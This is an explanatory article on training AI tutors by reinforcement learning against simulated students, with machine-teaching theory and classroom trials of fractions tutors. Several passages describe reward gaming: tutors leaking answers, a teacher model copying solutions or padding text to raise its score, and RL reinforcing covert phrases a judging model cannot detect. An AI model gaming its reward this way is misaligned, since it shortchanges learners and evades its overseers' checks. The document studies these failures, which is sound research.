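# Training AI tutors by reinforcement learning on simulated students' learning

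## How a tutor model is trained on a simulated student's test results

An AI tutor is a program that teaches a person one to one, usually through a conversation about a problem the person is trying to solve. For decades engineers wrote these programs by hand, including every feedback rule. Large language models, neural networks trained on very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, have greatly reduced that work. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, that a single prompt is now enough to create a fluent conversational tutor.

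Fluent AI tutors tend to give the answer away. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) attribute this to how the models are trained. The initial training text mostly pairs questions with answers, and later training on ratings of single replies favours help that looks useful immediately. Such ratings don't reward a question that helps the student only five turns later. Developers can ask for more restraint in the prompt, but no prompt covers every judgement a teacher has to make. They can also train the model to imitate tutoring transcripts, but according to Macina and colleagues, this makes the model somewhat worse at solving problems itself.

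A tutor can also be trained by reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores what the program does instead of supplying example answers. The program tries many things, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a tutor, the natural score is whether the student has learned. Collecting that score from children would take too many lessons (10,000 problems taught eight times each is already 80,000), so researchers use a simulated student, usually a second language model. They still have to express learning as a number, and a simulated student's score may be a poor guide to whether a human student would learn.

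### One training episode

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) train a tutor model using a simulated student. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour). The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model of similar size whose weights never change.

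An episode begins when the training program draws a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer. The pool holds only problems that the student model, working alone, solves in 1% to 60% of 64 attempts. A lesson can add little when the student already solves a problem more often than that, and the tutor would get almost no training signal from a problem the student never solves.

Then the two models talk. Either the student opens with an attempt, which may be right, wrong or half right, or the tutor opens by prompting the student for one, with the choice made at random. They alternate until the tutor ends the conversation or it reaches 16 turns. In some runs the tutor also writes private planning notes, which the program removes before the student model receives the text.

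In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the rule that picks the next action in a given situation. Here the policy is the tutor model. Given the conversation so far, $s_t$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to every possible next utterance $a_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the tutor's turn is sampled from that distribution. One complete run from the first turn to the final score is a *rollout*. The simulated student is part of the environment, which the policy acts on but cannot rewrite. The student's replies are also sampled, so the same hint can lead to different results in different rollouts. The tutor sees only the student's words, so a good tutor has to ask questions to find out what the student is able to do.

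When the dialogue ends, the student model takes the post-test. In this training loop the test is the problem they have just discussed, and the student attempts it $K$ times without further help but with the dialogue still in front of it. The program checks each attempt $\hat{s}^{(k)}$ against the known answer $s$ and takes the fraction that match:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[\hat{s}^{(k)} = s]$$

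If the simulated student answers correctly in six of eight attempts after the dialogue, the score is 0.75. This score is the *reward*, which the tutor is trained to increase. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also subtract a penalty when a judging model finds that the tutor leaked the solution or taught badly. Researchers usually report the solve-rate gain, which is the success rate after the dialogue minus the rate before it.

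The whole lesson gets one score. If the tutor asked one excellent question and wasted its other seven turns, the score doesn't distinguish the good turn from the rest. The last step is to use that score to update the tutor's weights, and the update depends on exactly what the student's score measures.

### What a student with fixed weights can learn

Training updates the tutor's weights but not the simulated student's, so the student can "learn" only through the text in its context, meaning the words it receives as input before it writes. Macina and colleagues accordingly define the student's state of knowledge as whatever the dialogue history enables the student to do. Unlike a human student, the simulated student retains nothing from the lesson once the transcript is removed.

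Suppose the problem is to find the price of twelve pens that sell at three for two euros. If the tutor writes "so the total is 8", the answer is in the student model's context, and the model only has to copy it on the test. If the tutor instead asks a question that leads the student to write "twelve pens make four groups of three", that line is also in the context, and the model can continue from it. Both lessons may lead to a perfect score on the same problem, but a person would probably learn more from the second.

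The post-test measures what a particular dialogue enables a particular student model to do immediately afterwards. The simulated student doesn't forget overnight, get bored or stop trying. An advantage of this setup is that every dialogue on a problem starts from an identical student, which no classroom experiment can arrange. The tutor also can't lower the student's starting score, because the researchers measure it before any dialogue begins.

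The measurement is also noisy. Macina and colleagues estimate the student's success rate from 16 attempts before the dialogue and 16 after. If the true success rate is one half, an estimate from 16 attempts has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so two dialogues whose scores differ by a couple of correct answers may well be equally good.

### From scores to weights

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues update the tutor with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced for training models on mathematics. The older standard approach trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and compares several attempts at the same task with one another. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula. For attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

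$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the tutor has four separate dialogues on one problem, and the student scores 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the tests that follow them. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes everything the tutor wrote in the dialogue that scored 1 more probable and everything it wrote in the dialogue that scored 0 less probable. The two dialogues that scored 0.5 push in neither direction. Some programs compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator, which changes ±1.41 to ±1.22 but leaves the signs the same. The 2025 experiments used groups of eight dialogues.

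GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the text's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that an update gains nothing by changing the probability beyond a set range. It also penalizes drift from a reference model. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues mask the student's turns so that only the tutor's words count in the update, and each of those words gets the same credit.

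GRPO only compares the students' scores with each other, so it ignores the absolute level of success. If all four students score 1, all four advantages are zero, even if every tutor simply announced the answer. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on variants of the method, points out that programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose instead that three students fail every attempt and the fourth gets one right out of sixteen. The fourth dialogue then has an advantage of +1.73, which is larger than the perfect lesson received above, though the one correct answer may have been luck. Luck averages out over thousands of problems, but a systematic shortcut, such as stating the solution, does not, because it repeatedly wins the comparison.

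Subtracting the student's starting success rate would not change any of this, because all dialogues in a group share the same problem and the same starting rate.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a tutor model on pairs of possible replies at the same point in a conversation. One reply in each pair is marked as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other. The marks can come from human raters, a judging model or a prediction of how the student will do next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, using a simple loss function.

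DPO is usually *offline*, meaning that the data are collected before training starts and don't show what would have followed a reply that nobody recorded. The GRPO loop above is *online*, because the current tutor generates each round of dialogues. The difference matters more in conversations than in single answers. Offline training teaches the tutor's sixth turn on conversations that an older tutor steered, and after some training the tutor might never reach those points itself. Online training avoids this mismatch but requires running the student model throughout, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues warn that the randomness of simulated dialogues can make training unstable or wasteful of samples.

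### Why success with help is not learning

GRPO and DPO both train a tutor to give responses that earn higher scores or marks. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), cautions that such a reward is at best a proxy for what people want and that training tends to over-optimize it. A field experiment with human students shows that a tempting proxy in tutoring, whether the student gets the problem right while help is available, can be badly misleading.

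Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, during mathematics practice. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes from the 9th, 10th and 11th grades took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, then the students practised on set problems and sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

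Only the practice period differed between classes. Students in the control group had their books and notes. A second group had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT whose prompt contained the current problem and a request to help solve it. The third had "GPT Tutor", the same window with a longer prompt that included the correct solution, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and an instruction to give hints without giving the answer. Independent graders marked the work on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below for the two GPT groups are the control average plus the estimated effect.

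| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 |

During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam an hour later, the GPT Base students did 17% worse than the control group, who had never had the tool. The GPT Tutor students did about as well as the control group, with a margin of error that allows a gain of about 0.02 at most. GPT Tutor's longer prompt removed the harm, but almost none of its practice gain carried over to the exam.

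Bastani and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's mistakes explained why the GPT Base group learned less. They sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered practice scores, as one would expect if students used the replies. But they found no sign that it affected the matching exam problems, where students who had learned the wrong method should have repeated it. The most likely explanation is that students copied the replies without learning from them. Students also misjudged the effect. The GPT Base group did not think it had learned less, and the GPT Tutor group believed the tutor had improved its exam performance.

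The experiment covered one school and one subject with a model from 2023, and students took the exam in the same session, so it cannot show what they remembered a month later. Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) have since supported the basic finding, reporting from randomized trials with 1,222 participants that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working unassisted.

The choice of reward matters because, in the table, GPT Base beats no tutor on practice scores but comes last on exam scores. A simulated student that takes its post-test with the whole dialogue still in context can read everything the tutor wrote, so its score is more like a practice score than it appears.

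### What the test is, and who the student is

Tutor designs differ first in the test they use. The student may retry the tutored problem with the transcript in view, as in the loop above, or solve a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. Macina and colleagues use the second kind of test. Other designers reward the tutor for the student's next answer, or have a model grade the conversation without using the student's results. A test close to the lesson takes little compute and gives a clear signal, but it is also the easiest to pass by copying.

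They differ just as much in how they simulate the student. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a language model that makes its own mistakes and did not tell it to act like a pupil. Other projects prompt a strong model to play a confused child, but Macina and colleagues object that such students fake their errors and learn unnaturally well. Older tutoring systems used statistical models of how practice changes the chance of a correct answer. Adak and colleagues insist that the simulated learner is part of the training method, not a neutral instrument. If it is easy to exploit, the tutor is rewarded for the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Of the 88 tutoring studies they coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task.

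## Optimal teaching of a learner whose rule is known

A simulated student is a guess about how people learn, whereas machine teaching, a branch of learning theory, assumes the teacher knows exactly how the learner learns. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) defines the problem as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target. The teacher starts with the rule to be taught and works back to examples that will produce it in the learner, the reverse of ordinary machine learning.

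A teacher who already knows the answer still has to work out how to teach it, because she can't copy what she knows into a student's head. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic, and who teaches this skill by choosing rock samples to show. If she has an accurate model of how the student learns from samples, she can calculate which ones to choose.

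Zhu and colleagues write the calculation as one optimization inside another:

$$\min_{D}\ \|\hat{w}-w^*\|^2+\eta\,|D| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat{w}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(x,y,w)+\rho\,\|w\|^2$$

The right-hand part is the learner's procedure. It takes the lesson $D$, a set of items $x$ with labels $y$, and finds the $w$ that fits them best. The loss $\ell$ measures the misfit, and $\rho$ sets how strongly $w$ is pulled toward zero. The left-hand part is the teacher's problem, which is to choose a lesson that brings the learner's result $\hat{w}$ close to the target $w^*$. Each example adds a penalty $\eta$.

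Zhu and colleagues also let any measure of the teacher's dissatisfaction replace distance, and any cost replace the number of examples. The cost could be the mental effort an example demands of a human student. If the measure is the learner's error rate on a test, the teacher doesn't need a description of $w^*$. The tutor models of the previous section fit this form, with the dialogue as the lesson and the student's failure rate on the post-test as the quantity to reduce.

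### How many examples a cut-off takes

Suppose a program has to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above it are labeled positive, and numbers below it are labeled negative. The true cut-off is 0.3, and the program should find it to within 0.001.

A passive learner receives random numbers with their labels and can only conclude that the cut-off lies between the highest negative number and the lowest positive one. With $n$ random numbers, the gaps between neighbours average about $1/n$, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples.

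An active learner picks its own questions. If it asks about 0.5 and is told "positive", it discards everything above 0.5. If it then asks about 0.25 and is told "negative", it discards everything below 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so after ten questions the interval is 1/1024 wide.

A taught learner needs two examples. The teacher shows 0.2995 as negative and 0.3005 as positive, and any learner that fits both labels must put the cut-off between them. If the required precision rises to one millionth, the passive learner needs about a million examples and the active learner about twenty, while the taught learner still needs two.

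Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this count into a general measure. They consider a class $C$ of possible yes-or-no rules, called concepts, one of which is the target. A teaching sequence for a concept $c$ is a list of labelled examples that fits $c$ and no other concept in the class. If $T(c)$ is the set of all such sequences, the *teaching dimension* is

$$\mathrm{TD}(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min_{\tau\in T(c)}|\tau|$$

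which is the length of the shortest adequate lesson for the hardest concept. For cut-offs on a grid of 1,000 positions it is two, because one example on either side of the cut-off excludes every other position.

Goldman and Kearns require a lesson to work for every learner that sticks to concepts consistent with the examples, however it chooses among them, so the teacher doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. Some simple rules therefore take many examples to teach. Suppose a learner believes that a spelling rule either holds for all 1,000 words on a list or has exactly one exception. The teacher can teach any particular exception by showing that one word, but has to show all 1,000 to teach that there are no exceptions, since each word excludes only one possibility. If the learner stops considering the no-exceptions rule, the teaching dimension drops from 1,000 to one.

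### When the teacher has the wrong learner in mind

A teacher who knows the learner's algorithm can often use a shorter lesson, but that lesson may fail with other learners. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a line through the origin, $y = wx$, where the target slope is 1. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, learns the slope from the single point (1, 1). Ridge regression shrinks its estimate towards zero. From one point it learns the slope $xy/(x^2+\rho)$, so with $\rho = 1$ the true point (1, 1) teaches it a slope of only 0.5. The teacher can compensate by showing the false point (1, 2), from which this learner learns a slope of exactly 1.

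If the real learner has $\rho = 2$, the same lesson teaches it 2/3. An ordinary least-squares learner, for which $\rho = 0$, does worse still:

| Learner's shrinkage $\rho$ | Slope learned from the true point (1, 1) | Slope learned from the tailored point (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A teacher unsure of $\rho$ could repeat the true point. After $n$ repetitions the learned slope is $n/(n+\rho)$, so 98 copies bring the learner with $\rho = 2$ to 0.98 and the other two even closer to 1. A teacher with the correct value of $\rho$ needs nearly a hundred fewer examples. But the tailored lesson depends on a false label, which Zhu and colleagues say may raise ethical questions in education.

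They suggest that a teacher unsure of a student's $\rho$ can give a few examples, ask the student for a prediction and revise its estimate. If it has to teach several students with one lesson, it can choose the lesson that minimizes the largest error among them. For learners with $\rho = 1$ and $\rho = 2$, the best single example of this kind is (1, 2.4), which teaches them slopes of 1.2 and 0.8.

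The teacher can also treat the student as a black box, trying lessons and observing the results without assuming any learning algorithm. Training a tutor model by GRPO is black-box teaching, since the only feedback is a score. This doesn't remove the mismatch, though, because the search still fits the lesson to whichever student produced the scores. If that student was a language model, the lesson may be wrong for a person in the same way that (1, 2) was wrong for the learner with $\rho = 2$.

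### Learners that change with every example

The learners discussed so far take in the whole lesson at once. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu and colleagues (2017) consider a learner that updates after each example and a teacher that picks the next example based on the learner's current performance. The teacher aims for the fastest progress towards the target rather than the smallest set of examples.

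Suppose the slope learner starts at 0, the target is 1, and each example moves the learner's estimate $w$ by $\gamma x(y - wx)$, where $\gamma$ is its step size. If the teacher uses only true points, each example multiplies the remaining error by $1-\gamma x^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, examples at $x = 1$ remove a tenth of the error each time, so the learner needs 22 of them to get within 0.1 of the target. One example at $x = \sqrt{10}$, about 3.16, removes the whole error. But if the real step size is 0.2, twice what the teacher assumed, the multiplier at that $x$ is −1. The learner then jumps back and forth between 0 and 2 for as long as the teacher keeps showing the same example, even though every label is true.

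The order of examples also matters. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the teacher's choices resembled curriculum learning, which presents easy examples before hard ones.

Scheduling flashcards is harder because the learner also changes between lessons. Zhu and colleagues describe scheduling vocabulary reviews as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a changing system. The program models the chance of recalling a word as a curve that decays over time, and it controls only when to show the word again.

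A made-up forgetting rule shows why the date of the test matters. Suppose that after a student first studies a word, their chance of recalling it halves every four days. A review brings the chance back to 100% and lengthens the halving time by the number of days since the last study. A review after one day therefore raises the halving time to five days, and a review after seven days raises it to eleven. The rule is a crude version of the well-established finding that people remember material longer when their reviews are spaced out.

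| | Review after 1 day | Review after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recall when the review comes | 84% | 30% |
| Chance of recall just after the review | 100% | 100% |
| Chance of recall a week after the review | 38% | 64% |

A program rewarded for correct answers at the review will learn to review early. If it is rewarded for recall immediately afterwards, the two schedules earn the same reward. Only a reward for recall a week later favours waiting, and a tutor's reward cannot measure that if it is calculated by the end of the conversation.

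A real schedule also needs the right curve for each student and each word. Zhu and colleagues describe one approach that estimates word difficulty and differences between students from the whole population of users, so the schedule improves as more people practise. They name accurate cognitive models as one of the main challenges for machine teaching in education generally.

### Passing the answer in code

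Goldman and Kearns required a lesson to work on every consistent learner because a teacher and learner who may agree on anything in advance can cheat, which learning theorists call collusion. Suppose the items are the numbers 1 to 1,000, the cut-off lies somewhere between 1 and 500, and the two have agreed to add 500 to it. To convey a cut-off of 100, the teacher shows item 600, and the learner subtracts 500 and ignores the label. One example is enough for any cut-off, but the learner is decoding a message instead of learning from evidence.

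The demand also excludes lessons that most people would call fair. A teacher might always show the lowest positive item, and a learner who expects helpful examples would get the cut-off from that item alone. Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, therefore let teacher and learner cooperate, subject to a condition. In the formulation that Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) give in *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, $T(c)$ is now the one lesson that the teacher uses for concept $c$, and there has to be a learner $L$ such that

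$$L(S)=c \quad\text{whenever } T(c)\subseteq S \text{ and } S \text{ is consistent with } c$$

In words, once the learner has received the lesson for $c$, further true examples of $c$ must not change its mind.

The add-500 code breaks this condition. Items 600 and 700 are both positive whether the cut-off is 100 or 200. A learner who sees both would have to answer 100, because 600 is the lesson for 100, and would also have to answer 200, because 700 is the lesson for 200. The lowest-positive-item convention meets the condition, because any further true example is either a higher positive or a negative, and neither changes the learner's answer.

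Other codes do satisfy the condition. Suppose the learner has to find out the answers to two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the teacher may reveal only one. Fallat and colleagues describe this kind of scheme:

| True answers | What the teacher reveals |
|---|---|
| Both no | The answer to question 1 is no |
| Yes to 1, no to 2 | The answer to question 2 is no |
| No to 1, yes to 2 | The answer to question 2 is yes |
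| Both yes | The answer to question 1 is yes |

The learner gets both answers, one from the example and the other from the teacher's choice of question. Further true answers never contradict these answers, so the condition holds. Fallat and colleagues prove that the saving extends to any number of questions, so a teacher can convey ten unrelated answers by revealing five. The learner gets the other five from the teacher's choice of questions, without working them out.

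They also object that such a code is ambiguous. The same four messages could have other meanings. For example, "the answer to question 1 is no" could mean "no to 1, yes to 2", and a learner has to find out which version the teacher uses. They propose a stricter condition that forbids a teacher's scheme if another teacher could use the same lessons to mean something else. Under this condition, the teacher again has to reveal both answers.

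*Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* points out that there is no generally accepted definition of collusion, and that a human teacher and a program may be unable to agree on a code anyway because they represent concepts differently. Two language models with similar training have more in common. Reinforcement learning also doesn't require them to agree on a code in advance, because it reinforces any wording after which this particular student answers correctly. A judging model can look for the tutor openly giving away answers, but a phrase that works on one student model for no reason a person could see is much harder to catch.

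### When the student really is a model

The risk of teaching the wrong learner shrinks when the intended student is a language model. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, released teacher models for such students in 2025, and Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) describe the training in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. Developers often improve a small model by *distillation*, training it on text that a stronger model wrote while solving problems. The stronger model learned to solve problems rather than explain them, and its text usually needs cleaning up first. Cetin and colleagues instead gave a 7-billion-weight model both the problem and its solution and trained it to write an explanation that connects the two.

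Two quantities make up the reward:

$$r = r^{\mathrm{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \lambda = 3$$

To compute $r^{\mathrm{SS}}$, the program gives a student model the problem followed by the explanation, and records the probability that the student assigns to each word of the correct solution. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, plus 0.01 times the lowest logarithm. The student doesn't have to produce an answer, so two explanations that fail to get the student to the solution still receive different scores.

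The penalty $r^{\mathrm{KL}}$ applies to the explanation itself. At each word, the program compares the teacher's probabilities, computed with the solution in view, with those of a student that has only the problem and the explanation so far. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. If the teacher is certain of the next word, the divergence is 0.69 when the student gives that word a 50% chance and 4.6 when the student gives it 1%. The penalty is the average divergence over the explanation plus 0.01 times the largest single value. It is therefore small for steps that the student could nearly have taken alone and large for numbers that appear without explanation.

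Cetin and colleagues trained the teacher with GRPO, in groups of 64 explanations, on just under 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They then trained new student models on the finished explanations, this time updating the students' weights, and tested them on other problems without explanations. The tests were a 2024 American mathematics competition (AIME), 500 competition problems (MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the average accuracy across the three tests for students with 7 billion weights.

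| What the student trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.17% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion weights | 46.60% |
| Explanations from the 7-billion-weight teacher | 49.50% |
| The same, from a teacher trained without the divergence penalty | 34.10% |
| The same, from a teacher trained without the lowest- and largest-value terms | 47.43% |

Sakana AI's announcement reports results of 26.3% for its own teacher and 18.9% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures match relative improvements over the untrained student, not accuracies. The scores of students with 32 billion weights, more than four times the size of the teacher, rose from 53.23% to 73.23% with the Sakana teacher's explanations and to 71.47% with DeepSeek-R1's.

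The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is small. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and with one attempt at each, the 7-billion-weight students solved seven after training on the small teacher's explanations and six after training on DeepSeek-R1's. But the small teacher was ahead on average at both student sizes, and also when the students trained on only 1,000 examples, so the lead is probably more than luck, and even a tie would be remarkable for so small a teacher.

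The effect of the divergence penalty is far too large to be due to chance. Without it, the teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it, which earns a high $r^{\mathrm{SS}}$ through copying alone. Students who trained on these copies ended up five points below students who had received no teaching, and on MATH they solved 95 fewer of the 500 problems than students of the full teacher. This is answer leakage, and the researchers could measure the damage because they tested students without the explanation.

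Removing the lowest- and largest-value terms did less harm. The teacher padded its explanations with restatements, which lowers the average penalty by diluting the few difficult steps, and the explanations grew to almost twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's.

Cetin and colleagues also checked whether the reward predicts learning. Before the reinforcement learning began, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem and ranked them by reward. They grouped the explanations by rank into 16 training sets and trained a new student on each. A set's rank correlated with its student's accuracy at more than 0.89. The best-ranked set gave 90% of the improvement that came from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

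The students that produced the reward and the students that took the tests came from the same Qwen family, so the assumed learner was similar to the real one. Language-model students can respond to teaching very differently from people, so the difference between the assumed learner and the real one is much larger when the tutor teaches people.

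## A fractions tutor and earlier systems: simulated gains against classroom results

Machine teaching assumes that the learner is known, but engineers who wanted a computer to choose lessons had to estimate the learner from students' answers alone. In 1960 Ronald Howard, a pioneer of the mathematics of sequential decisions, suggested that computers could fit the order of instruction to each student. Two years later his doctoral student Richard Smallwood tried such a program on real students.

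### How tutoring software posed the problem

These programs treat teaching as a series of choices. The action is whatever the program gives the student next, such as a problem, a hint or a worked example (a problem with its solution written out). The state is the student's current knowledge. The reward may be a later test score, the number of skills learned or time saved. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process because the program can observe the student's answers but not the student's knowledge.

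Many tutoring programs estimate that hidden knowledge by Bayesian knowledge tracing. For each skill the program keeps a probability $P(L)$ that the student has learned it. A student who has the skill still slips with probability $s$, and one who lacks it guesses correctly with probability $g$. After a correct answer the estimate becomes

$$P(L\mid\text{correct})=\frac{P(L)(1-s)}{P(L)(1-s)+(1-P(L))\,g}$$

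and the program then adds the chance that the student picked up the skill while working on the problem. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.4, with a slip rate of 0.1, a guess rate of 0.2 and a 0.2 chance of learning from each problem. One correct answer raises the estimate to 0.80 and a second raises it to 0.96. Tutors commonly move on to the next skill at 0.95, so this student is finished after two problems. But if students can really guess right half the time, the same two answers justify an estimate of only 0.81.

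Moving on at an estimate of 0.95 in effect rewards the program for a high estimate, and the lessons that raise the estimate fastest may not teach a student the most skills. The psychologist Richard Atkinson used a stricter reward in 1972, when he taught German vocabulary by computer. His learner model had three states for each word: unlearned, temporarily learned and permanently learned. The reward counted only words permanently learned by the end, which he measured with a delayed test. Compared with students who saw words in random order, students did 108% better when the program chose their words and 53% better when they chose their own.

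Beck, Woolf and Beal (2000), in *ADVISOR*, came closer to today's training loop. One part of their system learned from records of earlier students how students respond in different situations. A second part learned to teach by reinforcement learning, practising on students simulated by this model. Beck and colleagues hoped that automating the knowledge of how to teach would make tutoring systems cheaper to build. They trained the system to reduce the time students spent per problem, and it succeeded with real students as well as simulated ones. The time saved doesn't show that the students learned more, because a tutor can also save time by choosing less demanding activities.

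Time and task completion still appear in rewards. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes a reward that adds a large amount when the student completes the current task and subtracts a little for every time step. Those two terms alone could favour the kind of help that raised practice scores but not exam scores in the Turkish experiment. The reward also includes three terms drawn from theories of learning, including productive failure, which holds that students gain from struggling with a problem before they receive instruction.

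In 2016, Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues published a study of the learner model itself. In their Number Game, the student sees numbers that do or don't belong to a hidden category, such as multiples of seven or numbers between 64 and 83, and has to work out the category. The program plans which examples to show and when to stop and quiz the student. To do this, it needs a model of how people revise their guesses. The simplest of the three models the researchers tried assumes that a person holds one guess until an example contradicts it, then switches to another guess that fits. In the more complex models, the person remembers some earlier examples or weighs several guesses at once.

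Planned lessons generally worked better than random examples for human learners, but no single planner beat the comparison methods on every task. The hidden categories were new to everyone, so the planners didn't have to account for students already knowing different amounts, as they would in school subjects.

### The fractions tutor

Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill faced that difficulty with a web-based tutor that taught fractions to fourth and fifth graders. It covered naming, comparing and adding fractions through three types of activity: making sense of an idea, refining a procedure by solving problems, and building speed. Learning theory did not firmly establish how to order the three types, so the researchers hoped to work that out from data. Their program chose each student's next activity from a set of 155.

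The researchers first collected data from more than 1,000 students, who worked through the activities in a partly random order so that the data would cover many different sequences. They fitted a learner model to these data and used it to simulate how students would do on a test after 40 problems under different policies for choosing activities. Simulated students scored higher under an adaptive policy, which picks activities according to the student's answers so far. The researchers then assigned more than 300 new students to five policies. Post-test scores did not differ significantly between any of the policies, so the learner model had overestimated the benefit of the adaptive one.

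The baseline in this experiment gave only procedural problems, cycling through the three topics. Students on the baseline finished about 48 problems on average, while students on every other policy averaged 28 or fewer, because the procedural problems took the least time. In the simulation, every student had received 40. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill think the extra practice may have made up for the lack of variety.

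### Trying each policy on several learner models

A policy derived from a learner model tends to look good when the same model simulates the student, because the policy exploits the model's errors. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes fitting several plausible learner models to the same records, simulating every candidate policy on each model, and tabulating the results with a row for each policy and a column for each model.

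A made-up example shows how to read such a matrix. A student has four problems to do before a 16-point test, half of it on naming fractions and half on adding them. Each problem has a one-in-two chance of teaching its skill. A student who has learned a skill scores all eight of its points, and one who hasn't scores none. The three learner models disagree only about how the two skills interact:

- *Separate skills*: a problem teaches only its own skill.
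- *Addition covers both*: an addition problem has the same one-in-two chance of teaching naming as well.
- *Naming first*: an addition problem teaches nothing until the student can name fractions.

| Policy | Separate skills | Addition covers both | Naming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate, starting with naming | 12 | 13.5 | 10 |
| Addition problems only | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |
| Naming until the student has learned it, then addition | 13 | 13 | 13 |

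A researcher who had only the *addition covers both* model would choose addition problems alone and expect 1.5 points more than from alternating. If naming has to come first, that policy teaches nothing. The third policy scores 13 under every model, assuming the tutor can tell when the student has learned to name fractions. It trails alternation by half a point under one model and beats it under the other two. A strict reader of the matrix would reject the third policy for that half point, while a more relaxed reader would call it the best bet. Choosing between these readings requires judging how likely each learner model is.

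*Robust Evaluation Matrix* applies the method to the fractions tutor and to a concept-learning task from earlier work. According to the paper, using the matrix could have shown in advance that a new policy for the fractions tutor might fail, and could have identified a policy worth trying for the concept-learning task.

The effect of a reward on a tutor's behaviour can depend on the learner model used in training. In *RL Reward Design in Personal Finance*, two Stanford students, Argento and Wu, trained tutoring policies under different rewards, including one for quiz results, one for success in scenarios and one learned from a judge's preferences. They used three learner models: Bayesian knowledge tracing, a version of it in which learning one concept affects others, and a neural network that predicts answers. With either form of knowledge tracing, the preference reward made the tutor spread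 its teaching over more concepts than the quiz reward did. With the neural network, it made the tutor concentrate on fewer. All three differences were statistically significant, but when Argento and Wu pooled the simulators, the effect of the reward fell just short of significance. Pooling results across simulators may therefore hide effects that run in opposite directions.

### The second fractions experiment

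After the null result, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill used the matrix to choose a policy for a new experiment. This time each simulated student worked for a realistic period, and the program drew the minutes for each problem from the records. The researchers started with a very simple policy that gave students the problems in order, beginning with those that earlier students had finished fastest. To make the policy adaptive, they had the program skip any problem whose skills the student had probably already mastered, using a probability threshold of 0.9.

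Many of the learner models put this policy ahead of the old baseline. The predicted advantage ran from 0.31 to 2.23 points on a 16-point post-test, and most models predicted at least one point. The researchers then compared the two policies on 220 fourth- and fifth-graders:

| | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average post-test score, out of 16 | 8.12 | 7.97 |
| Average gain from pre-test to post-test | 1.32 | 1.55 |

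On the post-test, the new policy's students scored 0.15 points lower than the baseline group. They gained 0.23 points more than that group, but the difference in gains was not significant and was smaller than the lowest prediction in the range.

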